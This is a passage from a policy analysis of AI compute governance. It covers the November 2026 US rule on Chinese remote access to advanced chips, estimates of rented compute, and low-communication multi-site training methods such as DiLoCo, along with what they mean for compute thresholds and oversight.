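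That month BIS began to examine the trade. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that BIS enforcement staff were drawing up two lists of countries. One was for countries with black markets that sent restricted chips to China, and the other was for countries where Chinese companies used such chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because this remote use was not illegal.

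The review followed the release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest American systems. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The Commerce Department had earlier shelved its own draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

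### How much compute Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Rented capacity is the largest part.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
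| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |

On these figures, renting added 56% to the compute that Chinese companies had at home. The added compute was even more useful for training, because many of the rented chips were newer and faster than any that Chinese companies could buy legally.

ChinaTalk estimated the rented figure with a simulation. It assigned a range of possible sizes to each known cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, narrowing the range where the number of chips was public, as with INF Tech. It added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The simulation repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible totals. The ByteDance cluster in Johor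 influences the result most, so an error about it would change the total noticeably. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would give a figure.

A second ChinaTalk article reached the same total of 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services and training runs need. The two writers did not compare numbers until they had finished, but their agreement is weak evidence because the second total depends heavily on an assumed share of chips in use. The article estimates that China needs at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that only 20% of the chips China has acquired are working at any moment. The total would be 5.6 million if the true share were 10%, and 1.9 million if it were 30%.

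The second article also estimates that training alone needs about 128,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the rented capacity. Chinese developers could therefore do all of their large training runs abroad and still use most of their rented chips for other work. The estimate takes the compute that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds half to allow for under-reporting. Because it is based on V3, it may be too low for more recent models.

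The delay of a fraction of a second in sending signals between China and rented chips abroad hardly matters for large-scale training. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data with each other, but they are all in the same building, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and receive results. The Financial Times report also contradicts ChinaTalk's warning, made alongside its supply estimate, that the delay probably prevents Chinese companies from using rented chips for large-scale training.

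*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Excluding sales to China and to companies that do not run cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting what cloud companies set aside for leading American laboratories leaves about 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers lowers the figure to 9 million.

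The upper bound counts all the compute that anyone could rent commercially, so it is a very loose limit on Chinese rentals. The lower bound counts rentals that journalists have reported. King thinks the truth is probably close to the lower bound if those reports are accurate. Her lower bound and ChinaTalk's estimate rely on much the same public reports, so neither is much of a check on the other, and both could miss a large unreported customer.

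### A displacement ratio for the chip controls

The ratio in the previous section counted smuggled chips but left out rented ones. Including them again requires guessing how many foreign chips Chinese companies would have held without the controls. The earlier calculation assumed 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of a world total of about 20 million. This now looks low, because Chinese companies had access to 1.94 million foreign H100-equivalents even with the controls in place. A share of 20% to 25% seems more plausible for the world's second-largest AI industry, but it is still a guess.

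With a 20% share, Chinese companies would have held 4 million chips. They legally bought 460,000, so the controls reduced legal purchases by 3.54 million. Smuggled and rented chips together replaced 1.48 million of these, a ratio of 0.42.

| Foreign chips without the controls | Fall in legal purchases | Ratio with smuggled and rented chips | Ratio with half of Chinese-made chips added |
|---|---|---|---|
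| 3 million (15%) | 2.54 million | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 4 million (20%) | 3.54 million | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| 5 million (25%) | 4.54 million | 0.33 | 0.43 |

These figures use ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would raise each ratio by 0.05 to 0.08. Uncertainty about rented chips affects the ratios more. With a 20% share, ChinaTalk's range for rented chips gives ratios from 0.30 to 0.64.

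The ratio is too high if Chinese companies would have rented some of the capacity anyway. Alibaba and ByteDance serve foreign customers from Southeast Asia, and would want chips there whatever the United States allowed them to buy in China. If a third of the rented compute would have been rented anyway, the ratio for a 20% share drops from 0.42 to 0.32. ChinaTalk may also have counted capacity at clusters that were still growing.

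Other errors would make the ratio too low. Since mid-2025 the Chinese government has blocked many purchases of American chips, so US controls did not cause the whole fall in legal sales. If those blocks account for 500,000 of the missing H100-equivalents, the ratio rises to 0.49. Undiscovered rentals would raise it further.

The ratio describes how buyers respond to a ban. A Chinese developer without access to good chips might be unable to train a competitive model, so *m* was close to the whole value of the run. A rule that only required the developer to identify itself would give it much less reason to move its training.

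### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule takes effect without waiting for public comments, which in this case are due by 19 January 2027. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes its own.

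The rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips themselves and does not classify renting them out as an export. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to such a company's foreign subsidiary. BIS will decide applications case by case.

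The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company, its owner or operator has to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers American chips that a foreign manufacturer has built into its own servers, however small their share of the product's value.

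Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue to serve them without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for operators that plan to keep buying Nvidia chips and weaker for those that already have all the chips they need, although BIS can also put companies on the Entity List.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Shipments to companies based in the United States are exempt if someone in the supply chain files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The exemption does not apply to the first part of the rule. Oracle could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a country licence, but on the rule's wording it would still need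 a licence to run a large cluster there for ByteDance.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses what a shopper or social media user sees next. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It could also become a loophole, because the chips that run a recommender can also train a language model, and cloud companies generally say they do not inspect their customers' work. ChinaTalk estimates that China's main recommendation systems need only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. BIS could therefore be suspicious of a much larger cluster that was said to run only recommenders, although serving foreign users of Chinese apps would take more chips.

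### What the threshold catches

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, which matches Rhodium Group's conversion of the Diffusion Rule's cap. The threshold therefore equals the performance of about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newer B200s.

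At the sustained speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip used earlier, 760 H100s perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is a quarter of the amount at which the EU requires a developer to notify the European Commission, and less than a tenth of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier examples. The threshold of 760 H100s is about 130 times lower than the one in the 2023 presidential order, which applied to clusters the size of roughly 100,000 H100s.

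A cluster just under the limit could still do useful work. DeepSeek disclosed that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which match H100s in arithmetic speed. With 760 such chips, the run would take about five months. V3 dates from 2024 and is far behind the best current models, so the rule lets Chinese developers train small or outdated models abroad without a licence, but not keep up with the leaders.

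INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, well over the limit. The cluster could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and it could repeat DeepSeek's disclosed run in three weeks. Tan mentions an argument that understates this power, namely that a cluster of this size can adapt an existing frontier model but is orders of magnitude too small to train a new one.

BIS counts linked data centres together to stop operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A developer that wanted 10,000 H100s without a licence would need at least 14 unconnected suppliers, each renting it just under 760. Training one model on such scattered chips might not be technically feasible, and connecting the chips might make the sites "linked".

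### The rush to reserve capacity

Chinese companies expected some restriction. On 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule, Reuters reported that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed securing capacity abroad and that other companies had approached data centre operators. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that smaller AI laboratories were considering similar deals. They feared that Congress would act after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left the company over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of one of the smuggling investigations.

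Russia's importers did much the same when they stocked up in late 2021. But goods in a warehouse stay useful after a ban, whereas rented chips are useful only while the owner keeps them running. Because the rule also applies to existing services, a contract signed on 12 November guarantees little more than the 90 days. A developer with 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time if it started at once. The customers with five- to seven-year contracts have more to lose.

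### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a broader law, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed an early version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. By mid-November the Senate had not passed it.

The act would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access. It would not ban anything by itself, but BIS could then regulate the rental directly and penalise companies in the United States or abroad that broke its rules. Stanciuc reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could police cloud services at all under existing law. Tan thought BIS could already attach conditions to chips going to foreign data centres but had few tools for data centres in the United States. The November rule stays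 within the authority Tan thought BIS had.

An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Texas has not exported anything, so it apparently needs no licence to rent them to a Chinese developer. The new law would allow BIS to close this gap. It would also make the rule easier to defend if a data centre operator challenged it in court. Morrison Foerster already calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of past rentals contestable.

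### Where the training may go next

Tan predicted in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. Renting there is now the easiest lawful alternative for a company with nothing to hide. It could keep using the same kind of chips, and perhaps the same supplier, by moving its contract from Johor to Texas. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so the training would move from restricted data centres abroad to US ones that the government could monitor more easily. However, cloud providers would have no routine duty to report the training, because the government never adopted the 2024 proposal to require it.

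Companies that rent chips abroad gain less from switching countries than depositors did from switching tax havens. The licence requirement for data centres applies worldwide, so renting in the Gulf instead of Malaysia does not avoid it. Switching helps only if the new operator checks its customers less carefully or the local authorities do not mind. The five-country list may still push new data centres elsewhere, since a non-American company can import chips more easily where it needs no country licence. Chinese companies were already expanding in the Middle East in 2025.

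BIS has tried to discourage other governments from profiting in this way by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on the chips they can buy. Singapore's government responded that it does not condone companies using their links to Singapore to get around other countries' laws, and that it was consulting the affected companies (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026). Tax havens gave similar assurances in 2009, but many did only the minimum required.

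The obvious way for a developer to stay in Malaysia without a licence is to rent through a company that does not look Chinese. The rule requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but an operator may find it hard to trace a shell company's real owners and has little commercial reason to try hard. Tan adds that virtual private networks can hide where a customer is. This kind of evasion would make the training harder to see without moving the chips.

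Some of the chips might be smuggled into China instead. A data centre operator that loses its Chinese tenant has thousands of expensive chips and perhaps no other customer nearby, so it might sell them to smugglers who pay well. There is no evidence yet that this has happened, and strong demand for AI chips elsewhere should make it easy for operators to find lawful tenants.

Southeast Asian operators could also install Chinese chips, but there are not nearly enough of them. Replacing 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents would take more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in all of 2026, and customers in China want those chips too.

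If the rule ended all rentals and nothing replaced them, Chinese companies would lose 36% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates they have. The displacement ratio for a 20% share would fall from 0.42 to 0.13. The actual result will lie between these figures, but no data exist yet because existing customers can keep their chips until February.

### Arguments for and against the rule

Supporters mainly argue that it makes no sense to stop China from buying a chip while letting it use the same chip over the internet. ChinaTalk's estimates above support this argument, since rented chips replaced more than twice as much of the lost supply as smuggled ones. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Supporters also expect the rule to make chip sales a better bargaining tool, because a Chinese company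 that can rent Blackwells in Malaysia has little reason to care whether the United States will sell it an H200.

Many of the objections concern how China and other countries will react. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. Both sides later suspended their measures for a year, but China could restrict those exports again. Tan also reports a worry that foreign data centres will choose Chinese chips to avoid American paperwork, though this is less pressing while those chips are scarce.

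The rule may also be hard to enforce. BIS already struggles to check where chips go, and now it also has to find out who is using them. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, an early analysis, recommended against controlling Chinese access to cloud services because doing so seemed infeasible and might do harm. However, a threshold of 760 H100s exempts most cloud customers, and checking a few large clusters is easier than checking every customer.

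The objection most relevant to monitoring is that the United States may learn less about Chinese AI. As long as developers rented from companies that relied on American chips, the US government had at least a possible way to find out who was training what, though it made little systematic use of it. ChinaTalk and King both had to guess at the size of the trade, and ChinaTalk called for customer checks mainly so that the government would know how large it was.

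The rule could supply some of that information. To keep their Chinese customers, data centres will have to tell BIS who those customers are, and the applications due by February should give the first official picture of the market. But this works only if operators think they have a reasonable chance of approval. BIS has promised to review applications case by case but has not indicated how many it will grant. If it approves most of them and attaches reporting conditions, developers lose little by staying, and the rule will work much like a customer check. If it refuses most of them, operators that apply honestly will only be showing BIS which contracts to end, and the developers with the most to lose will look for an operator that does not apply.

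## Training one model across many sites

Renting abroad and buying chips are the simplest ways to leave a monitored cloud provider. If regulators blocked both, a developer could still split a training run among several clusters, each too small to attract attention. Egan and Heim expected some developers to try this, but in 2023 it carried a heavy technical penalty. Training methods published since then have greatly reduced it.

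### Why the chips normally sit together

In ordinary training, thousands of chips each process part of a batch of text and calculate small corrections to the model's weights, its internal numbers. They combine these corrections before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips update each other several times a second, which is easy over the fast cables inside a data centre but very hard over the internet.

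Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long training would take if a developer made no adjustment for slow connections. Training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 takes about 235,000 rounds of corrections. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, exchanging each round would take about eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

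### How low-communication training works

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It lets each site work alone for long periods:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for *H* steps without contacting the others.
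3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends that change.
4. The system averages the changes, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version to every site. The cycle then repeats.

Let *w*₀ be the shared weights at the start of a round and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ the weights that the *k* sites have reached at the end of it. The update is

Δ = [(*w*₀ − *w*₁) + (*w*₀ − *w*₂) + … + (*w*₀ − *w*ₖ)] ÷ *k*

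new *w*₀ = *w*₀ − α × Δ

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose a single weight starts at 0.50 and three sites move it to 0.47, 0.40 and 0.45. The average change is 0.06, so with α = 1 the new shared value is 0.44, the plain average of the three. DiLoCo adds momentum to this rule, which means that part of the previous rounds' movement carries over into the next update. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum gave much better models than plain averaging.

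The saving in traffic comes from *H*. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and each change takes four bytes, so that a full set of changes is 40 gigabytes. Suppose also that each site needs 20 seconds of computing per step and has a connection of one gigabit a second. Over 1,000 steps, each site would have the following costs:

| | Exchange after every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
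| Number of exchanges | 1,000 | 2 |
| Data sent | 40 terabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| Time spent sending | 3.7 days | 11 minutes |
| Time spent computing | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours |

The two methods produce different models because the copies drift apart while they train separately. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) describes two copies descending parallel valleys, so that their average lands on the hill between them.

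In the original experiments, infrequent exchanges between sites did little damage to the model. Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights at eight simulated sites that exchanged changes every 500 steps. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from conventional training with the same data and compute. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%.

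Later experiments were less favorable to multi-site training. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Charles and others in which training at eight sites instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

Other methods reduce the amount of data sent in each exchange. Sites can round the changes to fewer digits, or send only the largest ones and save the rest for a later round. They can also send one part of the model at a time while they continue computing, so that the chips rarely wait for the network.

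### What developers have trained this way

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first language model with 10 billion weights that contributors around the world trained together. Companies such as Hugging Face lent chips, and so did individuals, many under pseudonyms. At its peak the run used 112 H100s at 14 sites. The sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging changes to the weights. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations (FLOP) per weight for every token, or fragment of text, so 10 billion weights and a trillion tokens come to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

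The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants did so over the course of the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. Each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so these were not home computers. In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged their changes to the weights, which took only 70 seconds because the software compressed the changes more than 146-fold. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper's batch sizes and timings imply roughly 5,500 rounds, or 80 days of continuous training.

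Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, but Meta trained Llama 2 on nearly twice as much text. The result shows that the method works at this scale, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B is far behind the current leading models.

Not every project has gone as well. Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights that approved participants trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on the same test, about what random guessing would achieve. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) applied the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. This suits scattered chips because many machines can generate practice attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. But Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) note in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that INTELLECT-2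 did worse on later benchmarks than the model it started from, possibly for reasons unrelated to how its developers trained it. Prime Intellect, which made both INTELLECT models, trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

Google has developed the method for its own data centres. In ordinary DiLoCo, every site must wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version in which a central program merges the changes as soon as enough sites have sent theirs, while all the sites continue training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used this version to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of two to five gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation over the same distances. In tests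 on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with ordinary training.

### Legal thresholds and the largest runs

Covenant-72B is still well below the thresholds in current law.

| Run or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 0.13 |
| Consilience | about 3 × 10²³ | 0.6 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
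| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 21 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 208 |
| Largest conventional runs, late 2025 | several times 10²⁶ | about 1,000 |

SB 53 requires developers above its threshold to publish safety information and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million. The last row is based on Epoch AI's estimate that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The largest internet runs have probably grown since.

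Epoch AI also estimated that training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs were growing fivefold a year. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen, because the networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips.

The newest run suggests slower progress. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and their reports appeared 15 months apart, which implies about fivefold growth a year. At that pace the gap would not close. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but they are among the largest of their kind.

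Training over the internet could produce models large enough to need oversight under the law while staying far behind the leading laboratories, because the legal thresholds are fixed and the frontier keeps moving. If the compute used in the largest training runs on open networks grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, it would pass the EU's threshold in spring 2027 and California's at the end of that year. With fivefold growth, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029.

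The number of volunteers may limit training on donated chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network with the same raw speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to pass the EU's threshold but only a fifth of California's. Kryś and colleagues caution that training a model is very different from simulating proteins, so the raw speed overstates what such a network could do. Payment might attract more chips. The Covenant-72B project rewarded participants through a blockchain, and Epoch AI notes that Bitcoin miners have assembled about $30 billion of equipment.

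### Who divides a training run, and why

Large AI companies train one model across many sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that Google and the network equipment makers Cisco and Marvell are working on links between data centres in different regions. According to Kryś and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites, but expects developers to enlarge their single sites first.

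Reliability is another reason to train across many sites. Google's researchers simulated a run on 2.4 million chips, where some chip is always failing. Conventional training spent 40% of its time on useful work, compared with 86% for 16 groups that trained independently, even when the conventional run could continue with fewer chips. Training in separate groups also lets Google use spare chips wherever it has them and combine old and new chip models in one run.

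The companies would train across many sites even without monitoring, and their sites are among the largest and most visible in the world, so none of this is displacement. A regulator would need to add up the compute from a company's linked sites, which mostly requires drafting the rule correctly.

The founders of open networks instead want people without a giant data centre to be able to train large models together. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million. These projects announce their runs and usually publish the finished models, so they are hardly secret. Monitoring did not drive them out of the cloud, and some of their participants may even be using rented cloud chips.

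Training across many sites does leave a gap in coverage, because a rule aimed at cloud providers or single developers may not fit a model that 70 strangers trained together. Kryś and colleagues worry most about networks with no central control, where nobody could order a run to stop, though no such network existed when they wrote. Covenant-72B relied on a program called a validator to score contributions and choose which to include, and on Cloudflare, a commercial company, to store the data. A government could have approached either Cloudflare or the company that organised the run.

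Displacement would require a developer to divide its training to escape oversight, and no such case has been documented. Kryś and colleagues, Rahman, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, discuss it as something a developer might do, and none of them cites a real example. A successful attempt might stay secret, but developers have also had little reason to try. The American cloud rule never took effect, and the EU and Californian thresholds count a model's total compute wherever the chips are. A company that divided a run would still have to file the same reports, and would only be harder to catch if it didn't.

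Cost also discourages developers from dividing a run across sites. Rahman estimates by simulation that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over ordinary internet links would require about three times the hardware spending of the same run in one place. That extra 200% is more than the mark-up on smuggled chips or the one Russia paid for strategic goods, and far more than the 20% premium assumed earlier for renting from a foreign cloud company. Dividing a run therefore has a high *c* and would normally be a last resort.

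The threefold figure is uncertain. Rahman fitted the simulation largely to experiments on models with up to 16 billion weights at no more than 16 sites, and extrapolated well beyond them. He expects his assumptions about performance at larger scales to be pessimistic, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them implied. But he also assumes that the developer has plenty of good training data and that no updates arrive late or go missing. He finds that the finished model would usually be weaker than one trained with the same compute in a single cluster.

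A rule that covers only cloud providers gives a developer no reason to accept the penalty of training across many sites, because it could move the whole run to one cluster of its own. Developers have an incentive to split a run when a rule covers every cluster above a certain size. The US rule of November 2026 creates a similar incentive for Chinese companies abroad, though the rule counts linked data centres together.

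### Whether it undermines compute oversight

Rahman is the most worried. He argues that developers could now exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using clusters too small to require registration, and that the enforcement gap is growing. He accepts that the extra cost makes this approach unattractive today but expects some developers to pay it if regulation blocks them.

He and Barnett, who both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the problem to test a strict proposal that Scher and others published in 2025. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP worldwide and require even small clusters to register. Covenant-72B used about half that amount, so it would have been legal but subject to monitoring.

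Barnett lists 15 ways governments might lose the ability to restrain AI development, and distributed training is one of them. He rates it as difficult to reverse. He considers progress in algorithms nearly impossible to reverse, because published improvements steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. The two compound each other, since more efficient algorithms also let scattered small clusters train more capable models. He adds that close monitoring matters less to governments that rely on legal liability or company reports and accept less certainty.

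Kryś and colleagues see the same weakness but draw a milder conclusion. They expect low-communication methods to make it much easier to split a training run among cloud providers, and they think work on customer checks is progressing too slowly to prevent this. But these methods only give a developer more choice about where to put its chips, and it still needs just as many. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that open networks discover, so Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to stay ahead and chip export controls to remain useful.

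Much of the disagreement comes from differing goals for oversight. Multi-site training is a small problem for a government that wants to know what the leading laboratories are training, because a laboratory could not triple its hardware costs and keep up with its rivals. It is a serious problem if the government wants to prevent anyone from training a model above a fixed size, and it gets worse each year as the number of chips needed falls. The goal of a cloud reporting rule is closer to the first.

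*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that regulators cannot verify compute figures even for ordinary training, so they lose little in this respect when training is spread across sites. The EU and the United States have relied on companies' own reports. Cloud billing records could already provide a partial check. Software can recognise AI training on a cooperative provider's machines with 95% accuracy, but the accuracy falls when a developer spreads the work over several providers.

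### Responses to small clusters

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and require owners to report sales and disposals. Rahman considers it especially effective against training split across sites, because that method is less efficient and so requires more chips. The registry would have to include chips already in use, and it would miss smuggled ones.

Future chips could help keep the registry accurate. One proposal would have each chip answer signals from servers at known locations, with the response times showing the farthest away the chip could be. Another would have chips stop working unless their owner regularly renewed a licence. Ansari reviewed 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters that count a chip's operations, for instance, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another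 four years to become widespread. If work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be common between late 2031 and 2034, several years after open networks may have passed the EU's threshold.

Memory limits could take effect sooner. Most proposals base registration on a cluster's speed, but a cluster also has to hold the model in its chips' memory during training. Rahman therefore recommends also requiring clusters above a certain amount of memory to register, so that a developer using unregistered clusters would have to train smaller models or accept a much less efficient arrangement. Barnett thinks such a limit might be enough for now. If it weren't, governments could require smaller clusters to register, but they would then have to track many more owners.

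Whistleblower rewards can help expose a large secret project because it needs staff to buy, install and maintain its chips. The longer the project runs and the more sites it has, the more people could report it. Governments could combine rewards with financial investigations and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. However, states may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres, which Barnett regards as a separate threat to any international agreement.

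Barnett lists monitoring internet traffic as a possible response that a skilled opponent might defeat. Rahman expects it to fail against any determined developer and has more confidence in registries and informants.

Barnett's plan would also restrict research into distributed training. This would hinder Google and other companies, which develop these methods to cope with power shortages and failing chips. The restriction may also come too late, since Google has already published the update rule and much of the later work, and the Covenant-72B project has released its model for anyone to download.
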